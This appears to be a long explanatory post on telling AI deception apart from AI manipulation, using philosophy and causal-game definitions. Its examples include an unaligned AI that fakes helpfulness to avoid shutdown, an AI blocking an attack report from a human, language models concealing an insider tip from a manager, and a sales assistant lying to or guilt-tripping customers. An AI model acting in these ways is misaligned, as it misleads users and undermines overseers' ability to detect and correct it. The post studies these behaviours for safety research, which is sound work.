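# Where AI deception and AI manipulation come apart: the cases that separate them

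## Two questions about influence: was a false belief produced, and was reasoning bypassed?

Deception and manipulation are both ways of influencing people, and the two words are often used interchangeably. Philosophers mostly distinguish them but disagree about how they differ, and until recently they were considering only how people influence each other. AI developers now need to consider the distinction too. A chatbot that sells, advises or keeps someone company can change that person's mind in many ways, and whoever trains or tests it has to decide which ones count as faults. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) observes that most earlier research on influence by AI models dealt with persuasion or deception, while much of the interest among the public and regulators is in manipulation.

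### The everyday terms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the traditional definition of a lie is roughly a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that the hearer will believe it. By this definition, a lie doesn't have to be believed. A girl who untruthfully tells a friend that she got no homework has lied even if the friend doesn't believe her. A lie doesn't have to be false either. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in a cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the comrade turns out to be there. The prisoner lied, but he didn't deceive anyone about where the man was.

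To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that one does not hold oneself. Philosophers call "deceive" a success verb, meaning that if no false belief results, there was at most an attempt to deceive. Many philosophers use "mislead" more broadly, for causing a false belief whether or not one means to. For example, someone who announces a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, misleads a listener who comes expecting C. S. Lewis.

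People can also mislead on purpose without saying anything false, often through implicature, which is what a hearer reasonably takes a statement to convey beyond its literal content. In the standard example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she answers that she has to work. She hasn't said that she isn't going, but Alan will conclude that she isn't because he assumes she was answering his question. If Barb knows she doesn't have to work, she has lied. If she does have to work but knows she is going to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying. The inference depends on the question as much as on the answer. If Alan had asked what she was doing that day, he would have concluded from the same answer only that she was going to work.

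Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, and it succeeds only if they hold up when the other person weighs them. Coercion is the use of force or threats to control what someone does. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the robber's "Your money or your life" as the usual example. The victim who hands over the money may be reasoning perfectly well, because the robber has made all the other options terrible.

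Manipulation is harder to define. The working definition here is influence that gets around or impairs the target's reasoning. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". What else manipulation requires is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most existing accounts by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

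Accounts of manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure each fit some cases well and others badly. If bypassing reason means skipping deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then guilt trips and nagging don't qualify, though most people would call them manipulative. If it means any influence that isn't strictly rational, then dressing up for a date also qualifies. The trickery account covers Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicion, but it has trouble with nagging, where the target knows exactly what is going on. The pressure account covers nagging but not misdirection. Some writers require that the influence be hidden, which also has trouble with nagging. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) found no consensus definition to apply to AI. It sorted existing proposals by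 four ingredients (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and found difficulties with including any of them in a definition.

### A result and a route

People usually identify deception by the false belief it produces, and manipulation by how it influences its target.

The AI literature follows this pattern. The definitions below differ on whether the system must have beliefs or intentions, but all of them require a false belief in the target. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, applies the term to behaviour that in practice induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives, whether or not the system has anything like a mental state. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) restates an earlier behavioural definition by Park and colleagues, the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, which also doesn't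 require that an AI have beliefs or goals. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) keeps belief and intention in the definition but infers both from the system's behaviour.

Work on manipulation puts more emphasis on whether reasoning was bypassed. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, with influence that gets past deliberate scrutiny by hiding the influencer's intentions or exploiting emotional and cognitive weak spots. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation by its process, as circumventing or degrading someone's capacity to reason. On their view, an attempt does a kind of harm even if the target's mind never changes. In experiments with 10,101 participants, they measured process and outcome separately and found that how often a model used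 manipulative cues did not consistently predict how well it changed people's beliefs or behaviour. They counted any change of mind, whether or not the new belief was true, so the experiments don't quite compare bypassed reasoning with false belief. The results do suggest that the outcome can't be inferred from the process alone.

The two questions overlap in some definitions. Some philosophers hold that deception requires the false belief to rest on evidence that the deceiver brought about. On this view, if Andrew operates on Ben's brain and Ben wakes up believing that there are vampires in England, Andrew has not deceived him. Akbulut and colleagues count misrepresenting information as one way to bypass a person's reasoning, which makes many lies count as manipulation.

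We can ask two yes-or-no questions about any piece of influence: did it produce a false belief (the result test), and did it bypass or impair the target's reasoning (the route test)? The answers can combine in four ways. Two of the examples below come from Cohen's *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?* (2023): a man in a bad mood who gets rid of a stranger with a quick lie, and a mother whose guilt trip works on her daughter even though the daughter knows what her mother is doing.

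| | Reasoning bypassed or impaired | Reasoning intact |
|---|---|---|
| **False belief** | Iago works Othello into a jealous rage over an affair that never happened | A stranger asks if the street leads to the market; the man knows, and says he has no clue |
| **No false belief** | The mother recalls all the hardship of raising her daughter, and the daughter gives in over a trifle | A doctor shows a patient good evidence for taking a drug, and the patient takes it |

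Not everyone accepts these intuitive placements. Some philosophers hold that all deception is manipulation because a false belief already spoils deliberation, and Akbulut and colleagues also call deception a special case of manipulation. Others, including Robert Goodin in his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*, hold the reverse, that manipulation is inherently deceptive. Cohen argues that the two overlap but neither includes all of the other.

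### How to read a causal model

People's intuitions about such cases differ, which is one reason to want definitions precise enough to calculate with. Formal definitions use causal models, which are diagrams of variables and arrows with rules for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a small causal diagram of a system that recommends content. The system shows a user either political or apolitical posts. The posts affect the user's opinions, and both the posts and the opinions affect how much the user clicks.

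Opinion is a chance variable, whose value follows from a rule, usually with some randomness that the model leaves unexplained. Posts is a decision variable, which has no rule until an agent supplies one, called its policy. Clicks is a payoff variable, or "utility" in technical terms, and the agent's best policy is the one that maximizes the expected payoff. Diagrams commonly show chance variables as circles, decisions as squares and payoffs as diamonds, although *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) uses octagons for payoffs. An arrow into a decision, often dotted, is an information link, which marks something the agent can observe before choosing.

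A structural causal game is a causal model that includes the decisions and payoffs of several agents. Sahbane and colleagues use two-agent games in which a signaller, S, influences a target, T.

The main operation is holding a variable fixed, which means replacing its rule with a constant, deleting the arrows that run into it, and recalculating everything downstream. Nothing upstream changes, which is how fixing a variable differs from observing it. Observing that a user clicked lets one infer something about which posts the user saw, whereas forcing the click gives no information about the posts.

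Holding a variable fixed also separates the routes by which posts affect clicks. If we fix the user's opinion and vary the posts, any remaining effect on clicks must travel along the direct arrow, because the route through opinion is closed. Everitt and colleagues also show how to isolate the route through opinion. They keep the default post in front of the user but set the opinion to whatever it would have become after a different post $d$. The resulting number of clicks, $U_{O_d}$, reflects only the influence of $d$ that passes through opinion. Someone with the model can therefore work out by arithmetic how an influence reached the user.

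### A repair plan and five messages

In a simple example, an online shop has an AI sales assistant that earns a commission on every repair plan it sells. The plan costs 100. The device has a 10% chance of failing, and a repair without the plan costs 400. The assistant's data includes the true failure rate, which the customer does not have.

The customer cares only about expected cost. Buying costs 100 for certain. Refusing costs 400 multiplied by the failure rate that the customer believes in, plus anything unpleasant about the act of refusing itself. If $p$ is the believed failure rate and $g$ is the felt cost of saying no, on the same scale as the money, then the customer buys when

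$$400p + g > 100.$$

With no felt cost, the customer buys the plan only if they believe the rate is above 25%. At the true rate, refusing the plan costs the customer 40 on average, so a customer who buys it for 100 pays 60 more than the cover is worth.

Modeled as a causal game, the case has a chance variable for whether the device fails, a decision for the assistant (which message to send) and a decision for the customer (whether to buy). The payoffs are the assistant's commission and the customer's costs. Two more chance variables, the believed rate $p$ and the felt cost $g$, lie between the two decisions. The message can influence both, and either route is enough to make a sale. If we hold the purchase fixed at "buy", the assistant earns its commission whatever it writes. Sahbane and colleagues base their formal notion of intention on comparisons like this.

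Here are five messages that the assistant might send.

- **(a)** It tells the customer that 30% of these devices fail. This is a lie.
- **(b)** It tells the customer that 30% of the devices that people handed in for inspection had failed. This is true, since people tend to hand in devices that are already giving trouble. The customer takes 30% to be the rate for all devices.
- **(c)** It gives the true rate of 10%, and the customer understands it. The assistant then dwells on how long it has spent helping with the order, and the guilt makes refusing feel like a cost of 70.
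- **(d)** It gives the true rate of 10% and stops there.
- **(e)** It gives the true rate in the middle of a very long run of accurate figures, broken down by component, climate and year of manufacture. The customer loses the thread and comes away believing 30%.

| Message | Believed rate | Expected repair cost | Felt cost of refusing | Total cost of refusing | Buys at 100? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
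| (a) false 30% | 30% | 120 | 0 | 120 | Yes |
| (b) true figure about inspected devices | 30% | 120 | 0 | 120 | Yes |
| (c) true 10%, then guilt | 10% | 40 | 70 | 110 | Yes |
| (d) true 10% | 10% | 40 | 0 | 40 | No |
| (e) true 10% amid too much detail | 30% | 120 | 0 | 120 | Yes |

The figures for (a) and (b) assume that the customer believes the assistant. A customer who knew about the commission might discount what it said, which would lower the believed rate, perhaps enough to lose the sale. The guilt appeal in (c) succeeds by a smaller margin than it seems, since the felt cost is 70 and has to exceed 60. Messages (a), (b) and (e) leave the customer with the same belief and the same calculation to make, although only (a) contains a false statement.

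## How causal models define deception

Whether the shop assistant's messages deceive the customer depends on how we define deception, and there are two formal definitions for causal games. The newer one is based on what the signaller intends. The older one leaves out intention and compares what the target does with what it would do if it could see the truth. Francis Rhys Ward of Imperial College London contributed to both. The two definitions give the same result for simple bluffs, but different results for a signaller that leaves someone mistaken as a by-product of doing something else. Their results only partly match for a signaller that withholds a report it hasn't read.

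### Intention plus a false belief

The definition that Sahbane and colleagues use comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt. A signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition $\phi$ when all of these hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false.
3. S does not believe $\phi$.

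This is nearly the philosophers' definition. The main change is that S has to intentionally cause T's decision rather than T's belief. These games have a variable for what T does but none for what T thinks, so the definition has to describe T's beliefs in terms of T's behaviour.

It does this by treating belief as acceptance. An agent believes $\phi$ if it acts as though it had observed $\phi$ to be true, and would act differently on observing $\phi$ to be false. A man who leaves his umbrella at home believes, in this sense, that the day will stay dry if he would have taken it on seeing rain coming. A man who never carries an umbrella fails the second condition, because he would go without one even in a downpour. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) describes such an agent's belief as unidentifiable from its behaviour. It also lists two results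 from the 2023 paper: an agent cannot believe $\phi$ and not-$\phi$ at once, and it has no false beliefs about anything it observes directly.

Acceptance is all-or-nothing. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 30% and leaves the umbrella behind counts as believing that it will stay dry, just like someone who is certain of it. If it then rains, both had a false belief, even though the first person's estimate may have been sound. The games below depend heavily on this simplification.

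Acceptance is useful because we can apply it without settling whether an AI has a mind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) takes a similarly practical approach to belief. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom a system has a belief insofar as attributing that belief to it helps us predict what it will do. On a rival view, a real belief needs some internal structure that reflects the proposition, such as a sentence in an inner language of thought.

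### The war game

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees this before deciding whether to attack. T earns 1 for attacking a weak S or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. S earns 2 if T doesn't attack. S also earns 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

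Suppose T attacks whenever S retreats and holds back whenever S defends. S's payoffs are below, with a last column for a hypothetical case in which T never attacks.

| S's type | Defends (T holds back) | Retreats (T attacks) | Retreats, if T never attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 | 2 + 1 = 3 |

A weak S gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. A strong S defends as well. T therefore always sees S defend. Because S is strong nine times in ten, T earns 0.9 on average by holding back and 0.1 by attacking. Neither side can do better by changing its policy alone, so the two policies are a Nash equilibrium.

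Now suppose S is weak in a game, and let $\phi$ be the proposition that S is strong. T holds back, as it would if it had observed that S was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed that S was weak. T therefore falsely believes that S is strong.

S does not believe that it is strong, although the reason is less obvious than it looks. S knows its own type, but it defends either way, so its behaviour doesn't respond to $\phi$ and it fails the second half of the test for belief. By the same test we can't show that S believes it is weak. The definition requires only that S lack the belief it induces in T. (In applying this condition to the war game, Sahbane and colleagues write that S does not believe that it is weak. This must be a slip, since the proposition is that S is strong.)

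Starace and colleagues restate this condition for algorithms and add the requirement that the algorithm's behaviour would differ if $\phi$ were true. Read strictly, this means S would not count as deceptive, because S would also defend if it were strong. The original wording gives the more sensible result, at least for a bluffer, because bluffing means behaving as one would if the bluff were true.

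The remaining condition is intention. S intends an outcome if S would no longer mind choosing some alternative policy once that outcome was guaranteed. Here the alternative is the honest policy of defending when strong and retreating when weak. As things stand, a weak S would lose 1 by switching to it. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would earn 3 by retreating and only 2 by defending, so it would prefer to be honest. A weak S therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, so it intends T's decision not to attack.

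All the conditions hold when S is weak, which happens in one game out of ten, so S deceives T in those games. In the other nine, S sends the same signal but T's belief is true. Whether the policy counts as deceptive therefore depends on the situation, and an observer who saw only that S defended could not tell which games were deceptive.

### What makes an outcome intended

To tell an agent's aims from side effects, we can ask whether the agent would still act if the outcome were certain anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob wouldn't light the fire if the insurance money were certain to arrive anyway, so he intends to collect it. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car,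 even though he knows the fire will destroy it.

In this simple form, the test misses some intentions. A donor may give to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, when no one of these reasons would be enough by itself. If she were guaranteed one of these benefits without donating, she might still donate to get the others. The 2024 paper therefore allows an agent to intend several outcomes together, but requires the set to be as small as possible. This excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter that the donor also receives.

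Chance causes a different problem. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into minefields, but sometimes a signal doesn't arrive and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it then enters a minefield, the spy gets what he wanted without causing it. The paper handles this by defining intention relative to particular settings, each of which is one way all the chance events could turn out.

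Put formally, an agent with policy $\pi$ intends the outcomes of some variables $Y$ in the settings $W$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right],$$

and no smaller choice of $Y$ or $W$ would do. The left side is the payoff that the agent expects from its actual policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if, in the settings $W$, the variables $Y$ still took the values that $\pi$ would have given them.

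In the war game, always defending earns S an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9, while the honest policy earns 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. If we fix "no attack" in the settings where S is weak, the honest policy earns 3, and the inequality holds. Also fixing it where S is strong wouldn't change the honest policy's payoff, because an honest S defends when strong and T already doesn't attack. So S intends for T not to attack only when S is weak, which we couldn't learn from the simpler test.

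This version also corrects an earlier account by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, which allowed an agent to intend something it had no power over. If a user sometimes falls asleep with a video app running, that may be the best outcome for an algorithm that is rewarded for watch time. The earlier account would say the algorithm intended this outcome, but the new one rules this out because the algorithm's choices don't affect whether the user falls asleep.

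Ward and his co-authors prove a result that will matter a good deal for SmartVault. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a path of arrows from the agent's decision to the agent's payoff. The fire affects Alice's car, but no arrow leads from the car to anything Bob cares about, so Bob cannot have intended that effect. One can often rule out intention this way from the diagram alone, without any numbers.

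The paper gives the definition in two forms. In the subjective form, the causal model represents the world as the agent believes it to be, and we need to know the agent's payoffs. In the behavioural form, an observer fixes an outcome in the actual environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. The two forms give the same answers if the agent always adapts optimally and only departs from an alternative policy for a strictly higher payoff. Real systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

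Experiments on GPT-4 tested the behavioural form by adding sentences to the prompt saying that an outcome was already assured. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not treat themselves. When the prompt added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is some evidence that it had intended the user to get help. In another trial, a user asked for an English translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated them. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Taken at face value, this result implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

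The paper suggests two explanations for that result. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the extra sentence named it, or the sentence may have led GPT-4 to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. In a diagram we can fix one variable and leave everything upstream unchanged, but a sentence in a prompt can change how the model understands the whole situation. A test of this kind is therefore weaker evidence about a language model than it would be about S in the war game. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* finds a similar obstacle with role-play, where the right interpretation depends on what the model believes about the scenario.

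### Deception as an incentive

In an earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), Ward, Toni and Belardinelli tried to avoid the concepts of belief and intention entirely. They defined an incentive to deceive in stages, starting from a Nash equilibrium.

1. S has an incentive to influence a variable if S could have played some worse policy that would have made the variable come out differently, whatever best responses the other players chose.
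2. S has an incentive to signal a hidden variable $V$ to T if S has an incentive to influence T's decision, and would lose it if T could observe $V$. To check this, we draw an extra arrow from $V$ to T's decision and solve the game again.
3. S has an incentive to deceive T about $V$ if S has an incentive to signal $V$, and T acts differently from how it would act on observing $V$, with S's policy unchanged.

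"Signal" is slightly misleading here, because S can have an incentive to signal $V$ even when its best policy is to reveal nothing about $V$.

Their main example is a shutdown game between an AI, S, and a human overseer, T. The AI is aligned with human preferences ($V = 1$) or unaligned ($V = -1$), with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. It chooses to help humans ($D^S = 1$) or not ($D^S = -1$). The human sees this and either leaves it running ($D^T = 1$) or shuts it down ($D^T = -1$). The payoffs are

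$$U^S = V D^S + 10 D^T, \qquad U^T = V D^T.$$

An aligned AI gets 1 point for helping, an unaligned AI gets 1 for refusing, and either gets 10 for staying on. The human gets 1 point for shutting down an unaligned AI or leaving an aligned one on, and loses 1 for making the wrong choice.

If the AI naively did what it liked, the human's best response would be to shut it down whenever it refused to help. An unaligned AI would then get 1 − 10 = −9, but by helping it gets −1 + 10 = 9. So the AI always helps, and the human never shuts it down.

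At this equilibrium the AI has an incentive to influence the human's decision, because under the naive policy the human would have shut it down half the time. That incentive would disappear if the human could observe the AI's type, because the human would then shut down unaligned AIs and leave aligned ones running, whatever the AI did. The AI therefore has an incentive to signal its type. The human never shuts the AI down at this equilibrium but would do so half the time if they knew its type, so the AI also has an incentive to deceive.

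The intention-based definition gives the same result. If an unaligned AI were certain to stay on, it would get 11 by refusing to help and 9 by helping, so it helps in order to stay on. The human acts as though the AI were aligned and would act differently if they saw that it wasn't. The AI helps whether or not it is aligned, so it doesn't count as believing that it is aligned. The two definitions also give the same result in the war game. T never attacks, but would attack a weak S if it saw that S was weak, and S could not prevent this.

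Under the 2022 definition, deception amounts to a failure to signal the truth. Ward and colleagues call S's policy truthful if T, when it responds optimally, always acts as though it had observed $V$. They prove that in a two-player game where S has an incentive to signal $V$, S has an incentive to deceive if and only if its policy is not truthful. They also prove that truthfulness is best for T as long as S affects T's payoff only through T's decision. In the shutdown game, the human averages a payoff of 0 at equilibrium and would average 1 if the AI revealed its type.

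*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* describes a rough experimental counterpart to the extra arrow. Two open-weight language models, Gemma and Qwen, each play a trading agent that has used a secret merger tip. The agent's manager, Amy, asks whether it had received non-public information. In some versions Amy already knows about the tip, and in others she has only the agent's report. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

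These averages combine very different results for positive and negative framing. Gemma's gap was 59 points under positive framing and 8 under negative framing, while Qwen's was 25 and 1. A follow-up on how to word Amy's beliefs was inconclusive. The experiment also measured something slightly different from the definition. It tested whether the signaller's preference changes when the target already knows, whereas the definition concerns whether the signaller loses its influence over what the target does. Still, both models were less inclined to conceal the tip from a manager who already knew about it, as one would expect from the definition, though only slightly so under negative framing.

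### SmartVault: error as a side effect

The two definitions lead to opposite conclusions about SmartVault, a game that Ward and colleagues adapted from a problem the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed in its report on eliciting latent knowledge. ARC wanted to know how to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

A diamond is in a vault with probability one half. An AI, S, can see whether it is there. S can say so plainly, or it can give an accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for the human operator, T, to understand. Training rewards S with 1 for the prediction in coordinates and 0 for the plain answer. T reads the message, guesses whether the diamond is there, and earns 1 for guessing right.

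The AI always gives the coordinates. The operator learns nothing from them and guesses right half the time. With a plain answer the operator would be right every time, so the AI has an incentive to influence the guess. If the operator could look into the vault, the AI's message would make no difference, and some of the guesses would change. By the 2022 definition, the AI therefore has an incentive to deceive.

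Suppose that the diamond is missing and the operator guesses that it is there. Under the intention-based conditions, the operator has a false belief, because they act as though they had observed the diamond and would have guessed differently on seeing an empty vault. The AI sends the same kind of message whether or not the diamond is there, so it doesn't count as believing that the diamond is there.

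But the AI doesn't intend the guess. It earns 1 for the coordinates and 0 for the plain answer, and these payoffs stay the same if we hold the operator's guess fixed at "diamond". No arrow runs from the guess to the AI's payoff, so by the path result the AI cannot intend any guess. The operator's error is like Alice's car. Under this definition, the AI has misled the operator, or at least left them uninformed, without deceiving them.

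The intention-based verdict seems right in ordinary language, since a technician who answers in jargon because the job demands it has not deceived anyone. The 2022 definition also uses "incentive" in an odd sense. The AI would do just as well if the operator guessed correctly. It has an "incentive to influence" the guess only in the sense that its best policy affects the guess differently from some worse policy. Ward and colleagues acknowledge the issue and suggest that later work might separate intentional deception from influence as a side effect.

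Still, the broader definition has practical appeal, because the operator loses just as much whether or not the AI intends the error. Someone who wants a guarantee that a safety-critical system will not leave its operators with false beliefs may not care whether it intended to. A small change in the reward could also supply the missing intention. If the AI's reward also rose whenever the operator guessed that the diamond was safe, an arrow would run from the guess to the payoff, and the AI could start sending coordinates to reassure the operator.

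A definition can leave out intention without reaching the 2022 verdict. The survey *AI Deception* also leaves it out, but its formal definition has three other requirements: the target's action must actually or potentially benefit the signaller, the action must be a rational response to what the target believes, and that belief must conflict with the signaller's own. (The survey describes deception as inducing false beliefs, but under the formal condition the target's belief could happen to be true.) In SmartVault the AI gains nothing from the guess, so this isn't deception under the survey's definition.

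### A report that the signaller hasn't read

In the revealing/denying game, also from the 2022 paper, an AI and a human form part of a nuclear command system. An intelligence report either predicts an incoming attack ($V = 1$) or doesn't ($V = -1$). The AI, S, can deliver the report to the human, T, or block it, but doesn't read it. The human earns 1 for launching when the report predicts an attack or holding back when it doesn't, and −1 otherwise. The AI earns 1 if the human holds back and −1 if the human launches, whatever the report predicts.

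The AI's choice depends on how likely the report is to predict an attack. If the probability is 20%, a human who doesn't see the report holds back, and the AI earns 1. If the AI delivers the report, the human launches one time in five, and the AI averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it blocks the report. If the probability is 60%, a human who doesn't see the report always launches, and the AI earns −1. Delivering the report raises the AI's average to 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so it delivers the report.

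At 60%, the human sees the truth, so there is no deception under either definition. At 20%, the AI has an incentive to deceive as the 2022 paper defines it. Delivering the report would have changed what the human does, since the human never launches but would have launched a fifth of the time after seeing it. The AI could not have influenced a human who had already seen the report.

The intention-based conditions are more selective. Suppose the blocked report predicts an attack, and let $\phi$ be the proposition that it doesn't.

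- The AI intends the human to hold back. Blocking the report earns it 1. If the human were certain to hold back in this case, delivering the report would earn it 1 as well.
- The human holds back, as they would on reading that there was no attack, and would launch on reading that there was one. So they believe $\phi$, and $\phi$ is false.
- The AI does not believe $\phi$. If it had read the report and seen the prediction of an attack, it would still have blocked it, assuming that the human's policy stayed the same.

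So the AI deceives the human only in the one case in five where the report predicts an attack. In the other four, the human would have held back anyway, and their belief is true. The 2022 definition doesn't separate these cases because it applies to the AI's whole policy at once.

This verdict is harder to accept than the one on the war game. The AI and the human have the same information about the report, and each would put the chance of an attack at 20%. Yet the human counts as believing that there is no attack, while the AI counts as not believing it. The difference comes entirely from what each has to decide, because the contents of the report would change the human's action but not the AI's.

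Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can deceive without believing that the induced belief is false. The traditional definition requires the deceiver to know or believe that it is false, so the AI would not count as a deceiver. Thomas Carson's weaker version requires only that the deceiver not believe it to be true, and the formal definition follows this version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Michael, who has no idea what condition a bridge is in but convinces Gertrude that it is safe. If the bridge is dangerous, then on Carson's view Michael has deceived her.

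But Michael gives Gertrude a belief she didn't have before, while the AI only stops the human from finding something out, which is more like hiding part of a newspaper so someone won't read about an earthquake. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan called this negative deception. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks it may not be deception at all, because keeping someone ignorant is different from causing a mistake. Defining belief as acceptance doesn't capture that difference. A human who acts on the odds, with nothing better to go on, counts as having a belief, and that belief counts as false if the unlikely thing turns out to be true.

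In 2022, Ward and colleagues expected that a definition based on honesty, meaning that an agent accurately signals its own beliefs, would no longer count this game as deception. The current intention-based conditions still do. That may be good for safety because, as they warn in the same paper, a system could satisfy some definitions of honesty and still deceive by manipulating its own beliefs. For example, an AI could deliberately avoid reading the reports it blocks.

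Here are the verdicts side by side, with the survey's definition for comparison. That definition requires the two parties' beliefs to conflict, which rules out the unread report because the AI and the human assign the same odds.

| Game | Intention-based definition | Incentive-based definition | *AI Deception* |
|---|---|---|---|
| War game | Deception when S is weak | Incentive to deceive | Deception when S is weak |
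| Shutdown game | Deception when the AI is unaligned | Incentive to deceive | Deception when the AI is unaligned |
| SmartVault | No deception | Incentive to deceive | No deception |
| Unread report, attack 20% likely | Deception when the report predicts an attack | Incentive to deceive | No deception |
| Unread report, attack 60% likely | No deception | No incentive to deceive | No deception |

### Literal truth and the route to the belief

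S defends in the war game and the AI helps in the shutdown game, but nobody says anything false in either. We could relabel these actions as statements, for instance by replacing "help" with "claim to be aligned" or with a true remark that the human misinterprets. Every number above and every verdict would stay the same, as long as the payoffs and the human's responses did. A signal enters these models only as a value of S's decision, so a lie about a device's failure rate and a true but misleading figure with the same effect count as the same signal. This fits the philosophical definitions of deception, which don't require any statement, true or false.

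Both definitions also place few restrictions on how the signal works. The 2022 definition does require that S's influence vanish once T can observe the hidden variable. This excludes a signal that both misinforms and bribes T, if the bribe would still work on someone who knew the truth. Ward and colleagues included this limit because they saw no clear way to separate the two kinds of influence without modelling beliefs explicitly.

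Within that limit, both definitions apply however T came to be wrong. Suppose that S, in the war game, could slip T a drug that made any opponent look strong. T would hold back but would still attack if T knew for certain that S was weak, and T would have no other defence against the drug. Both definitions would treat the drug like the bluff, although some philosophers would deny that it was deception because the false belief wouldn't rest on evidence. The same goes for a signal that wears T out until T stops thinking about what a defending S might be hiding. To distinguish these cases from an ordinary bluff, the model would need variables for what happens to T between the signal and the decision, such as what T learns, how tired T is and what T attends to. Neither definition refers to such variables.

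## How causal models could define manipulation

Manipulation has no agreed causal definition. Researchers have proposed a checklist, a set of ingredients, a formula in modal logic and a four-word phrase, and these don't all cover the same cases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree on how to distinguish harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice. But the proposals contain most of the parts of a test we could run on the shop assistant's messages by arithmetic.

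### Benefit, plus any of three causes

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, gave the broadest definition. It concerns language agents, meaning AI systems that act only by producing text. Such an agent manipulates a human when the human registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits it, and the response comes from at least one of these causes:

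- something bypassed the human's rational deliberation;
- the human adopted a faulty mental state;
- the human was under pressure, because the agent attached a cost to not complying.

These are the same three families of philosophical accounts, joined by "or". "Benefit" can mean a higher reward or a lower loss on the system's training objective. The benefit condition distinguishes manipulation from error, which designers can't hope to eliminate entirely, but they have some control over what benefits the system. The definition doesn't require intent. Kenton and colleagues were particularly worried about systems that manipulate people into giving them better feedback, or that talk a human gatekeeper into giving them more freedom to act.

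By this definition, every message from the shop assistant that makes a sale is manipulative. The lie in (a) and the flood of figures in (e) both leave the customer with a false belief, which is a faulty mental state. The guilt in (c) is a form of pressure. Only the plain true rate in (d) is not manipulative, and it wouldn't be even if it made a sale. If the plan cost 30 instead of 100, (d) would sell it with none of the three causes present.

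So the definition covers many cases but doesn't separate (a) from (c). Whenever a signaller gains from someone's false belief, the deception also counts as manipulation. The third cause, read literally, also covers a robber's threat, so the definition doesn't clearly separate coercion from manipulation either. Kenton and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad, since it might include a story that plays on the emotions or a joke that needs a momentary false belief to work. They would rather know about all of these behaviours than miss some.

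That policy is reasonable for an alarm, but less so for a design requirement. A designer who knows only that a system is "manipulative" in this broad sense doesn't know what to fix. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that a disclaimer may help against hidden influence but do nothing about other kinds.

The benefit condition can also exclude too much. A version of the assistant that earns no commission might still use guilt trips it picked up by imitating human salespeople. The customer's experience would be the same, but if the sale brought the assistant no benefit, this wouldn't be manipulation under the definition.

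### The incentive to control someone's state

Carroll and colleagues found four ingredients in existing proposals: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Incentives are the easiest to put into a causal model, using what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive. An agent can have this incentive over a variable if a path of arrows in the diagram runs from the agent's decision, through that variable, to its payoff. In the recommender example, posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the system may have a reason to change opinions. For instance, if emotional users' clicks are easier to predict, the system could get more clicks by showing posts that stir up emotion.

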